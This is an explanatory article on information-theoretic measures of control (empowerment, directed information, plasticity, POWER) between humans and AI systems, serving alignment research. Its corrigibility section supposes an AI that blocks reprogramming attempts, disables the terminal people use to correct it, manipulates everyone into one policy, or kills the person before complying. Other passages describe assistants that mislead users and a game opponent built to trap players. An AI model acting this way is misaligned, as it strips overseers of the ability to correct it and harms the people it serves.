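# Relative and multi-agent empowerment: measuring how control is divided between humans and AI systems

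## Measuring control when more than one agent acts

Empowerment measures, in bits of information, how much an agent can affect what it will later perceive. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire proposed it in 2005, and researchers have since used it to steer simulated creatures that have no set task, to explain how people explore and to train AI assistants. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can reach more outcomes.

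Most work on empowerment has dealt with a single agent acting alone. When people live and work alongside AI systems, what they can bring about depends partly on what those systems do. An AI system's own control may grow at people's expense or to their benefit, and distinguishing the two cases requires some definitions.

Researchers usually state these measures in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and reward. A *state* is a full description of the world at one time step, such as who is in which room and which doors are locked. An *action* is what an agent does in that step. The state and action together determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule that says which action an agent takes, or with what probability, in each situation, such as "go to the kitchen when hungry" or "toss a coin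 at every door". A *reward*, a number attached to each state, represents the agent's goal. *Discounting* reduces the value of later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of its value and one two steps away for 81 percent, so a factor near 1 describes a far-sighted agent.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) gives two reasons not to measure an agent's control by counting the actions available to it: different actions may have the same result, and the same action may have different results on different occasions. Their companion paper of that year, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, describes the extreme case, in which an agent has a hundred actions but controls nothing because, as far as it can perceive, the result never varies.

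Empowerment is based on information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to work out how much a communication line can carry. It treats the agent's actions as the message sent and its sensor readings some steps later as the message received. If you can tell from the later reading exactly which action the agent took, the action controlled the reading, but if the reading gives no clue, it didn't.

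Shannon's starting point is entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome S before anyone sees it:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely rooms has 2. *Mutual information* is the part of that uncertainty that disappears for someone who learns the action A:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

This quantity depends on how the sender uses the line. Someone who sends the same signal every day transmits nothing, however good the connection. *Channel capacity* removes the dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any way of choosing signals could achieve. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's next n actions to its sensor reading at the end of them:

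Empowerment = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ), taken over all probability distributions on the action sequences

The agent in this definition picks its whole sequence of actions in advance. Abel and colleagues let it react along the way by using directed information, which measures influence in only one direction. If every action has one certain result, empowerment simplifies to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject.

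If a person in a four-room house can stay where they are or move to any other room in one step, their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a machine then locks the doors to two of the other rooms, the person has two options left and their empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A person confined to a single room has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Counting the rooms a person can reach measures their empowerment only if their choice determines where they end up. Suppose the machine leaves every door open but wheels the person into a room at random, whatever they ask for. They still end up in each of the four rooms a quarter of the time, but an observer who knows the request can't predict the room any better than one who doesn't. The mutual information between request and room is therefore zero, and so is the person's empowerment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025)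 criticize older measures of an AI's side effects on these grounds, because those measures check only whether states remain reachable, not who controls which states are reached.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues put a simulated agent on an unbounded grid, where five moves can take it to any of 61 cells, for log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits, then added a box it could push. When the agent could sense the box's position, its empowerment near the box rose as high as 7.79 bits, because it could bring about different combinations of its own position and the box's. When it could push the box but not sense it, its empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. An AI system could therefore lower a person's empowerment by hiding the effects of that person's actions, even if it removed none of their options.

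### Effective empowerment and POWER

Empowerment measures how much information an agent's actions could carry into later states if it were free to choose any actions, including ones it would never choose. *Effective empowerment* measures how much information its actions carry given how it actually behaves. The term comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which describes a method for training assistants to increase it. The method computes the mutual information between a human's current action and a randomly chosen later state, with nearer states more likely to be chosen, under the policies that the human and the robot actually follow. It then sums these values over time, with discounting. The motive is partly practical, since the available samples show what this human does, not what a more capable human might have done.

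The two measures can differ greatly. If the person in the four-room house uses only the kitchen and the bedroom, each half the time, their effective empowerment is 1 bit. If the machine then locks the other two rooms, empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1, but effective empowerment stays at 1 bit because the person never went there. Yang and colleagues illustrate effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key. They assign that agent the higher value even if it chooses not to leave. This seems too high by their own formula, because a key that the agent's policy never uses adds to its empowerment but not to its effective empowerment.

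*POWER*, in capitals to mark the formal quantity, starts from goals instead of information. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as an agent's average ability to obtain reward over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the current state, γ is the discount factor, and R is one possible assignment of rewards to states. V* is the discounted total reward that a perfect planner would collect under R, starting from s. The formula subtracts the current state's reward because the agent cannot affect it. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

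Suppose each room in the house has a reward drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A perfect planner walks to the best room within reach and stays there. The best of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), so the person's POWER is 4/5 with four rooms open and 2/3 with two. POWER does not fall to zero when the person has no control, because a prisoner confined to one room has zero empowerment but still has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of a single room.

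A state's POWER depends on which goals are averaged. Turner and colleagues note that if the only goal is to be in a certain dead end, that dead end has the most POWER. They also concede that perfect planning is a strange standard for real agents, since some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. An appendix gives a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows. They criticize empowerment for needing an arbitrary horizon, n. Salge and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that, with a long enough horizon, an agent in a maze can get anywhere from anywhere, so every position scores the same.

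### A machine that holds the locks

So far the machine has acted once and stopped. Let it keep control of the locks on two of the four rooms, and let a person who tries a locked door stay where they are, in one of the two rooms that never lock. The odds of where the person ends up now depend on both parties:

P(next state | person's action) = Σ π(m) × P(next state | person's action, m)

The sum runs over the machine's possible actions m, and π(m) is the probability that its policy gives to each. The person's empowerment is the capacity of a channel that includes this policy, so it can't be calculated without assuming something about how the machine acts.

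If the calculation uses the machine's actual behaviour, and the machine never locks a door, the person has 2 bits of empowerment. Assuming the machine behaves in the best way for the person also gives 2 bits, and assuming the worst gives 1. If the machine tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to lock both doors, the person has log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32 bits, if they must act before learning the result. If they can look at the locks first, the average is 1.5 bits. The difference follows from a general result reported by Salge and colleagues that an agent that can tell which situation it is in has, on average, at least as much empowerment as one that cannot. A person's measured control therefore depends on both what the machine does and how much the person knows about it.

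Published measures differ in which policy they assume for the other agents. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses the robot's actual policy. Yang and colleagues compare the value under the actual policy with the value under a reference policy, such as that of an assistant that acts at random. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, by Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), each agent instead treats the other agents' actions as noise on its own channel and finds its best way of using the channel given that noise. The agents do this in turn until none can gain by changing alone, a state called a Nash equilibrium.

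Shah and colleagues tried this on two simulated pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic tendon, each with a motor at its hinge. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one down through the tendon. With motors of similar strength, both could get upright, but each usually had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. When the right-hand pendulum was controlled to raise the left-hand one's empowerment instead of its own, the left one got upright in many cases where it could not have alone.

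The method oddly makes two different assumptions about other agents. An agent uses the equilibrium to calculate how much empowerment a state offers, but when it then picks its next move, it assumes that all the others do nothing. This kind of mismatch is easy to introduce, and the results are still interesting.

### What the definitions leave open

The pendulums suggest that whether one side's control reduces the other's depends on the coupling and on what each side is trying to do, and older work points the same way. *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) treats the shared world as a single channel on which two senders transmit. Each sender has a maximum rate, and the two rates together cannot exceed the channel's capacity, so in general only one of them can send at full rate. For example, suppose two people share a staircase lamp with a switch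 at each end. Either person has 1 bit of control over the lamp if they know the position of the other switch. But the lamp has only two states, so their rates can never add up to more than 1 bit. If each person had their own lamp, there would be no conflict. Salge and colleagues describe the same range of outcomes for agents that each maximise their own empowerment. In some settings one agent can gain only what another loses, and in others all end up with high empowerment.

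Measuring control among several agents also requires deciding whose power counts and how to add it up. When Shah and colleagues had a simulated flock of 100 act to raise one member's empowerment, that member's empowerment rose, but the other 99 aligned with each other and lost their own freedom of direction. An AI assistant devoted to a single user might similarly reduce the freedom of other people nearby. Adding up everyone's empowerment in bits doesn't solve this problem. If one person's choice shrinks from two rooms to one while another's grows from 128 rooms to 256, the first loses 1 bit and the second gains 1 bit, so the total stays the same even though the first person has no choice left.

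The hardest question is how to count power that the machine could withdraw. If the machine holds two locks and never uses them, the person has 2 bits under a measure based on its actual policy, but only 1 bit under a worst-case measure. The person keeps the second bit only as long as the machine leaves the doors alone. The choice of measure may not matter much for a door lock, but it matters a good deal more if the machine is an AI system that controls most of what a person can reach.

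## How far one agent steers another: measures from information theory

When two agents respond to each other, their actions can be closely related no matter which of them is in control. Suppose a person calls out one of four commands at random at each step, and a machine carries it out. The mutual information between calls and moves is log₂ 4 = 2 bits per step. If the machine instead chooses among the four moves at random and the person calls out each move after it happens, the mutual information between moves and the calls that follow them is also 2 bits per step. Mutual information is symmetric, I(X; Y) = I(Y; X), so it can't distinguish a person who directs the machine from one who only describes its moves.

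In 1990 the information theorist James Massey proposed a measure called *directed information*. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) traces the measure back to Hans Marko, who in the 1960s wanted a mathematical description of human dialogue. Marko also analysed the behaviour of two monkeys and named two patterns. In "dictator" behaviour, one animal acts more unpredictably than the other and also has more influence on it. In "hero" behaviour, both are about equally unpredictable, but influence still runs mainly one way.

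### Directed information and its conservation law

Write X(1:i) for everything X did from step 1 to step i. The directed information from X to Y over n steps is

I(X → Y) = Σ I(X(1:i); Y(i) | Y(1:i−1)), for i from 1 to n

Each term is the information that X's behaviour so far gives about Y's current behaviour, beyond what Y's past gives. X therefore gains no influence by repeating something Y did earlier.

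Over ten steps with the obedient machine, the directed information from person to machine is 20 bits. In the other direction it is zero, because the machine's past moves don't help predict the person's next command. If the person instead repeats the machine's moves, the directed information from person to machine is zero, and from machine to person it is 18 bits rather than 20, because the person's first command has no earlier move to repeat.

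In both cases the two directions add up to the total mutual information between the two records. Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that this always holds, a result that Abel and colleagues call the conservation law of directed information:

I(X; Y) = I(X → Y) + I(Y ↪ X)

The hooked arrow marks a delay of one step. The return term counts only what Y did before X's current action:

I(Y ↪ X) = Σ I(Y(1:i−1); X(i) | X(1:i−1)), for i from 2 to n

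*The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) explains that, without the delay, anything the two did in the same step would count twice, once in each direction. The obedient machine would then have 20 bits of influence over the person who commands it, and the two directions would add up to 40 bits even though the records share only 20.

Directed information can still be positive when one agent has no influence on the other. If a radio broadcasts random instructions and the person and the machine both follow them, the formula gives the person 2 bits of influence per step over the machine, even if the machine can't hear the person. *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), a set of research notes, argues that such measures ignore common causes, though its author is less sure of this after reading work that connects directed information with causal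 diagrams. Directed information is also hard to estimate from data because, as Tsur and colleagues point out, it depends on the probabilities of whole sequences, in which early steps may affect much later ones.

### One agent's plasticity is the other's empowerment

Massey's formula compares two records of equal length that both begin at the first step. Abel and colleagues define a *generalized directed information* from any window of X's behaviour to any window of Y's, which could measure, for example, how far Monday's instructions affected what a machine did on Friday. For each step in Y's window, it adds the information that X's window up to that step gives about what Y does, beyond what Y's whole past and X's behaviour before its window already give. Because X's earlier behaviour counts as already known, the measure doesn't attribute the effects of Sunday's instructions to Monday's. The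 conservation law still holds, with the total now conditional on both agents' earlier behaviour.

They then define an agent's *plasticity* as the generalized directed information from its observations to its actions, which measures how much what it sees changes what it does. An agent has no plasticity if it always does the same thing, or if its actions depend only on the time or on its own past actions.

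Their first main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. In a short proof, Abel and colleagues model an agent as a rule that turns the history into probabilities for the next action, and an environment as a rule that turns the history into probabilities for the next observation. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns either rule into the other. The agent's plasticity is the information from observations to actions. Observations are the environment's outputs and actions are its inputs, so the same expression is also the environment's empowerment.

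An agent's environment may be another agent. Abel and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob playing poker, where each observes the other's actions. Alice's empowerment then equals Bob's plasticity. With more chips, she can make a wider range of bets and so has more ways to influence him. It follows that if a person and an AI system observe only each other, the person's influence over the system equals the system's responsiveness to the person, so even a skilled person cannot influence a system that ignores them.

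"Empowerment" in this result means what the previous section called effective empowerment, because both agents' behaviour is fixed. A person who always gives the same command therefore has no measured influence, even over a machine that would have obeyed any command. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that an agent has zero plasticity in any deterministic environment. Measuring how steerable a machine is requires taking the maximum over the people or environments it might face, which their definition also allows.

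### The limit on influence in both directions

The second main result concerns the two quantities in a single agent. Take its observations from step a to step b and its actions from step c to step d. Its effective empowerment and its plasticity over that pair of windows satisfy

empowerment + plasticity ≤ m, where m = min{(b − a) log |O|, (d − c) log |A|}

Here |O| is the number of different observations the agent can receive, and |A| is the number of different actions it can take. By the conservation law, the two terms on the left add up to a mutual information, which can't exceed the entropy of either record. That entropy is at most the number of steps times log |O| for the observation record, or times log |A| for the action record.

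The printed formula counts one step too few in each window. Abel and colleagues define their windows to include both ends, so a window from step 1 to step 10 has ten steps, but b − a is nine. The printed bound for the person with four commands is therefore 18 bits, although the obedient machine already gives that person 20. Replacing b − a with b − a + 1, and d − c with d − c + 1, corrects the formula.

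Abel and colleagues show that plasticity alone can reach the bound m by constructing an environment that sends random signals and an agent that responds to each signal with a matching action. The agent's plasticity equals m, so its empowerment is zero. This part of the proof requires that the agent have no more actions than observations and that the observation window be at least as long as the action window. The bound itself requires neither condition, but both quantities must be measured over the same pair of windows, because an agent could be highly plastic in one period and highly empowered in the next.

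They illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light switches at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing from watching it. In the rooms between, the mouse's control over the light gradually increases as the amount it can learn from the light falls.

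The conservation law divides up a total, but that total depends on how the two agents behave. These results therefore don't show that control between humans and AI systems is zero-sum, meaning that one side gains only what the other loses. Suppose each of the four commands combines a direction (left or right) with a speed (fast or slow). The person chooses the direction and the machine obeys, while the machine chooses the speed and the person repeats it in the next call. Over ten steps, the possible arrangements compare as follows.

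| Arrangement | Person's influence on machine | Machine's influence on person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the other | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Machine obeys the person | 20 bits | 0 bits | 20 bits |
| Person repeats the machine's moves | 0 bits | 18 bits | 18 bits |
| Person sets direction, machine sets speed | 10 bits | 9 bits | 19 bits |

Two agents who start by ignoring each other can both gain influence. A trade-off appears only as their total influence nears the ceiling. A richer set of signals raises that ceiling, which would be 30 bits with eight commands and eight moves. The theorem covers only the signals that pass between the two agents, so it doesn't limit what they might achieve together in the rest of the world.

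Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, took a first step towards training agents to maximise plasticity. A Bellman equation gives the value of a situation as the immediate gain plus the discounted value of what comes next. Theirs is

V(s, a) = max over π of the average of [log(π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a)) + γ V(s′, a′)]

where s and a are the current state and action, s′ and a′ are the next ones, and γ is the discount factor. The fraction compares the probability of the next action once the agent has seen the new state with its probability q beforehand. Lucas and Precup prove that repeated updating converges on a single solution, and that the agent never needs to randomise. In a test with two states and two actions, their method reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and zero empowerment. In a larger test the agent had to choose between a room where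 it could move freely and a room where every action led somewhere random, and it headed for the random one.

That seems a poor way to make an AI system responsive to people, since random noise would work as well as instructions. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) cautions that high plasticity may reflect mere reactivity, and proposes reporting it alongside a measure of how much the agent's internal parameters change. Lucas and Precup also acknowledge that their equation does not fully match the definition it came from, because policies with the same value under the equation could differ in total plasticity.

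### Influence over an AI's later policy

A person may care less about a machine's next move than about the rule by which it chooses all its later ones. *Corrigibility* is an AI's readiness to let people correct it. In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021), Turner, who also worked on POWER, measures one aspect of it as a channel capacity:

Corrigibility = max I(human's policy now; AI's policy at a later step n), taken over all probability distributions on the human's policies

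The calculation holds the current state and the AI's current policy fixed, and includes only human policies that a person could think of. A robot that copies a person's every movement scores zero, because its policy never changes. If a person can install any one of four new policies, the score is 2 bits. If the AI randomly blocks half of all attempts, keeping its old policy each time, the score falls to 1 bit. If it disables the terminal people use to reprogram it, the score is zero.

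Turner wanted the measure to penalise manipulation, and in simple cases it does. An AI that gets everyone to adopt the same new policy, whatever they set out to do, scores zero. Honest persuasion is not penalised as long as the person could have ignored it. But the definition includes no account of manipulation. One commenter objected that the measure works in toy examples, where the designer can write manipulation into the rules, whereas in practice an AI could use any form of manipulation the designer forgot to list.

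Another commenter pointed out that the measure takes no account of which policies are on offer. If there are 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones, free choice among the good ones scores about 100 bits and free choice among the bad ones about 166. An AI could also allow changes only to its behaviour in situations that will never arise, or accept corrections only on terms that nobody would agree to. Turner gives an extreme case in which the AI kills the person just before adopting the policy they asked for and still scores highly. The reply to the critics was that the definition is a measurement and not a proposal for making AI corrigible, and Turner concludes that optimising the measure would be unsafe for a capable AI.

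### Agents rewarded for influence

Researchers had by then already trained agents to seek influence over one another. In Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent receives the ordinary reward of a game plus a bonus for changing what other agents do. To compute the bonus, agent k considers other actions it could have taken and works out how agent j would have responded to each. Averaging over these gives j's behaviour as it would be without knowledge of k's action. The bonus is then

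c = Σ D[p(j's action | k's action, state) ‖ p(j's action | state)], summed over the other agents j

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. On average the bonus equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. It escapes the problem of the shared radio broadcast, because agent k varies its own action and holds everything else fixed. Jaques and colleagues describe the bonus as a social form of empowerment. It is a close relative of transfer empowerment, the influence of one agent's actions on what another perceives.

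They tested the influence bonus in two five-agent games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast. In both games, selfish play gets an agent more reward in the short run but leaves the group worse off. Groups that included agents with the influence bonus collected more in total than groups trained on the game's reward alone. In one run of Cleanup, the influential agent learned to stand still unless it was going for an apple, so its movements signaled to another agent that there were apples outside that agent's view.

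A second experiment let the agents send messages and rewarded them for messages that changed what others did. Agents that were influenced by messages more often also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues argue that this is expected because a listener can ignore messages and will learn to act only on useful ones. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare runs with different training settings, and a run that trained well might produce both attentive listeners and high scores. In a third experiment, each agent learned its own model of the others instead of having access to their networks, and the bonus for influence still helped.

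In a small additional test, one agent was shut in a box, and another could either let it out or keep collecting apples from an endless supply. Agents trained with the bonus opened the box in 88 percent of runs, while those trained without it never did. A boxed agent can do little in response to others, so releasing it gives the other agent more opportunity to influence it.

An agent that seeks influence may not be helpful, because the bonus would reward a threat as much as a helpful act that changed behaviour equally. Shah and colleagues observe that it rewards influence whether or not anyone benefits. Jaques and colleagues themselves note that influence can be uncooperative, and that their argument about messages depends on repeated contact. A sender who lies loses its audience over time, but it might gain from lying in a single encounter.

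### Influence without getting what one wants

The same problem affects measures of people's influence over machines. Suppose the machine with four commands is rewired to go left when told to go right, and right when told to go left. The directed information from the person to the machine stays at 2 bits per step, because each command still determines the move. A person who notices can swap the two commands, but one who doesn't notice, or has no time to adapt, keeps ending up in the wrong place despite having full influence by this measure.

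Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved how the two things are related. They add a quantity between them, *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Their result is a chain of inequalities:

floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

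The lower bound on a person's influence rises with their chances of reaching each of the goals they might have. So if people can reliably get what they want, they must have influence, but having influence doesn't guarantee that they get anything they want.

In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. Under the first robot policy, the person can flip any one of seven switches at each step, or none, but can't reach any of the goals. That gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. Under the second, the switches are frozen and the person can reach any goal. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 distinguishable courses of events and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits of empowerment. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the first policy, under which the person can't reach any goal.

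Goal revelation rules out the switches, which reveal nothing about the goal, but it doesn't detect crossed wires. In a second example, a person with two possible goals reaches the intended one 90 percent of the time, and goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the robot swaps the outcomes, the person never succeeds, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. These examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and no wires were crossed. Even there, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation only 57.8 percent of the time.

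Influence from machines to people raises the matching problem of manipulation. If an assistant gives one of four recommendations and the user always follows it, the assistant has up to 2 bits of influence per step, whether its recommendations are sound advice or lies. Turner suggests a way to tell the difference. After honest persuasion, people who like red shoes buy red ones and people who like blue shoes buy blue ones. If people buy red shoes whatever they like, something has overridden their preferences. Goal revelation would detect this, because purchases no longer depend on preferences. It would not detect an assistant that sold red shoes to everyone who wanted blue and vice versa, because purchases would still depend on preferences.

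To detect that case, a measure has to include whether people reach their goals. For this, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues need a list of the goals a person might have and a model of how the person would pursue each one, while much of the appeal of empowerment was that it needed neither.

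## Game characters that raise or lower a player's empowerment

A companion in a video game is a non-player character (NPC), controlled by the computer, that has to help a player whose plans it doesn't know. Designers usually write its behaviour by hand, and their rules often fail when the game changes in ways they didn't foresee. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton replaced such rules with a single objective based on empowerment. They argued that raising a player's empowerment helps the player achieve their goals, whatever those are. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius used the same kind of objective to create an opponent, by giving the player's empowerment a negative weight.

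### How the companion chooses an action

*Coupled empowerment* is a weighted sum of three terms:

score = α_P × (player's empowerment) + α_C × (companion's own empowerment) + α_T × (transfer empowerment)

*Transfer empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to what the player later perceives. The 2016 companion weighted the player's empowerment at 0.5, its own at 0.2 and transfer empowerment at 0.3. All three are averages over what might happen, because the companion can't predict exactly what the player will do.

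The test game is a simple dungeon in which the player has to get past enemies to reach a goal. In each round the player acts first, then the companion, then the enemies. Each of them can move one square, shoot or do nothing. For every action open to it, the companion goes through these steps:

1. It predicts how the enemies will respond, which is easy because they always chase or shoot at the nearest character on the other side.
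2. It calculates the player's empowerment in the resulting situation, over the player's next two moves.
3. It considers every action the player might then take, treating them all as equally likely.
4. It calculates its own empowerment and its transfer empowerment in each situation that could follow, over its own next two moves, and averages the results.
5. It multiplies the three terms by their weights and adds them up.

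It then takes the action with the highest total.

The lookahead is short because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with its length. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) mentions earlier work with 12 actions and 15 steps, which makes 12¹⁵, or about 15 quadrillion, sequences. A program can try only a sample of these, and a random sample may miss the few that cross a narrow bridge into a large new area. With a lookahead of two, the companion protects only the freedom the player could use within two moves.

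The first version of the companion also modelled the player as acting at random, with shooting the companion as likely as any other action, so it tended to avoid the player's line of fire. Guckelsberger and colleagues corrected this by leaving out any player action that would probably reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. They consider some such assumption strictly necessary for supportive behaviour.

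A second correction accounts for a character's health. In many games a badly wounded character can do everything a healthy one can, so its empowerment stays the same until it dies. The companion therefore ignored attacks that wouldn't kill the player within its lookahead. The corrected calculation assumes that wounds make actions more likely to fail, so a character with a quarter of its health left succeeds only a quarter of the time.

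### What each term does

The companion protects the player because it gives weight to the player's empowerment. In one scenario, an enemy was about to shoot the player, and the companion killed it. It would have done so even if the enemy had posed no danger to the companion. Any positive weight was enough. With a weight of zero, the companion would have been indifferent, because its sensors register its own health but not the player's.

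Transfer empowerment keeps the companion close enough to help. A character in a corridor can move in only two directions, so its own empowerment is low there. Without the transfer term, the companion would stay in the middle of a room while the player walked down the corridor. The companion followed the player when the transfer weight was at least 0.3, so the weight Guckelsberger and colleagues chose was barely high enough.

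The terms can also conflict. A companion directly beside the player blocks one of the player's moves, which lowers the player's empowerment, but one far away has little transfer empowerment. The companion settled on the squares diagonal to the player, where it was nearby without blocking a move.

The companion's own empowerment gives it a reason to stay alive, since a dead character has none. When enemies threatened both characters at once, the companion first dodged, letting the player take a hit. It then shot the player's attacker before the next hit could kill the player, and then dealt with its own attacker. When the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself. With no weight on its own empowerment, the companion would have had less reason to dodge, but still some, because a dead companion also loses its transfer empowerment.

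### From helper to opponent

Suppose a character can open or shut a door, and the player has 2 bits of empowerment with the door open and 1 bit with it shut. If nothing else changes, a weight of 0.5 on the player's empowerment makes opening the door score half a point more than shutting it. Changing the weight to −0.5 makes shutting it score half a point more, and the rest of the program can stay the same.

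The 2018 opponent used a weight of −0.5 on the player's empowerment, but Guckelsberger and colleagues also raised the weight on the character's own empowerment to 0.5, lowered the transfer weight to 0.1 and extended the lookahead to three moves. Comparing the two studies therefore doesn't isolate the effect of changing the sign, although the behaviour did reverse. On a platform surrounded by lava, which drains health, the opponent approached the player and got in the way. Once it could push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked the way back.

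Guckelsberger and colleagues then gave the opponent the ability to heal the player. It still pushed the player into the lava, but healed them whenever they were close to death, leaving them too weak to get out. The healing alone could be mistaken for a companion's behavior. They explain that keeping the player alive adds to the opponent's empowerment because it can still control a living player, while the player has hardly any empowerment. When they reduced the weight on the opponent's own empowerment, it let the player die.

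The evidence from both studies is qualitative. The researchers built small scenarios, watched what the characters did and published videos, and in the 2018 study they controlled the player themselves. They didn't measure how often players won or ask anyone what the characters were like to play with. They also used the same scenarios to correct the companion, choose its weights and judge it, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would behave in another game.

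### Empowerment of a whole group

The idea that agents can restrict one another and still all gain predates these games. In 2007, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv called empowerment a non-zero-sum utility in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*. They simulated grids of one to nearly a hundred agents, where no two agents could share a square. Empowerment was highest at intermediate densities and lowest when the grid was almost empty or almost full. The low value on an empty grid is partly a result of the design, because agents sensed only how crowded their surroundings were, so a lone agent could not perceive any effect of its moves. The result for full grids is easier to generalise, because agents that can't move control very little.

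In their later work, Capdepuy and colleagues treated the shared world as one channel whose capacity the agents have to divide. Another option is to ignore the division and maximise what the group can do together. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, tried this with agents that train together and come to rely on their partners' habits. Their joint empowerment is the capacity of the channel from everyone's actions, taken together, to the next state of the world:

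Joint empowerment = max I(all agents' actions; next state)

They also tested a form of transfer empowerment that measures one agent's influence on another's next action, rather than on what the other perceives, as the game characters' version did. This new form rewards agents for responding to each other. Unlike the influence bonus of Jaques and colleagues, it counts potential influence, so agents don't have to keep varying their actions to earn the reward.

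In one test, three agents had to reach three different landmarks without colliding. The results were as follows.

| Training method | Collisions | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard group training (MADDPG) | 53.3% | 80.5% |
| With the influence bonus | 70.3% | 61.9% |
| With transfer empowerment | 43.3% | 89.9% |
| With joint empowerment | 13.3% | 95.9% |

In a driving simulation with three cars, joint empowerment reduced collisions at junctions from 12.7 to 5.6 percent. All the agents in these tests were programs that shared a reward, and van der Heiden and colleagues left cooperation with humans to future work.

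Joint empowerment in this sense does not depend on who in the group has control. With the shared staircase lamp, for example, a person and a machine at the two switches can each have 1 bit of empowerment, and the pair also has 1 bit. If the machine disconnects the person's switch, the person's empowerment falls to zero, but the pair still has 1 bit. The sum of the two individual values would reflect the loss, falling from 2 bits to 1. "Joint empowerment" more often means this sum, which Yang and colleagues tested as a remedy for assistants that disempower bystanders.

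### Robots in a crowd

A robot crossing a busy hall has much the same problem as the companion in the corridor. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) trained a simulated robot on a reward that weighted the empowerment of the people around it at 0.75 and reaching its own destination safely at 0.25. They compared it with a robot trained with a similar method but no empowerment term.

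Over 500 trials with five simulated pedestrians, the empowerment robot took an average of 10.9 seconds to reach its destination, compared with 10.6 for the other robot. The pedestrians took 9.1 seconds with the empowerment robot and 10.7 with the other. They also took 9.1 seconds when the robot was invisible to them and had to do all the avoiding, so the empowerment robot did not slow them down. Thirty people then each steered a simulated pedestrian past the robots and gave the empowerment robot the highest ratings for social behaviour.

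Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of a Lost Metric*, used people's empowerment to evaluate robots whose design did not use it. Simulated pedestrians and a robot started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. Baddam and colleagues ran 500 trials with each of four navigation methods and averaged the pedestrians' empowerment over each trial. Empowerment fell as everyone converged on the centre, recovered as they separated, and was lower in larger crowds. It differed significantly between methods (p ≈ 10⁻²⁶⁵), and two of the four methods differed from all the others.

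A high score on this metric doesn't mean that a robot is considerate. A collision ends a trial early, so methods with low success rates can still score well, as Baddam and colleagues acknowledge. One method drove straight ahead and succeeded in only 5 percent of trials. Part of the fall in empowerment comes from pedestrians getting in each other's way, which they would do without a robot. The program learns its model of the person from observed movements, so it seems to estimate something closer to effective empowerment. Baddam and colleagues call for user studies to test whether the metric matches what people perceive.

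### Choosing the weights

When an action would raise the player's empowerment but lower the companion's own, the weights decide what happens. If transfer empowerment stays the same, the companion gives way whenever

α_P × (player's gain) > α_C × (companion's loss)

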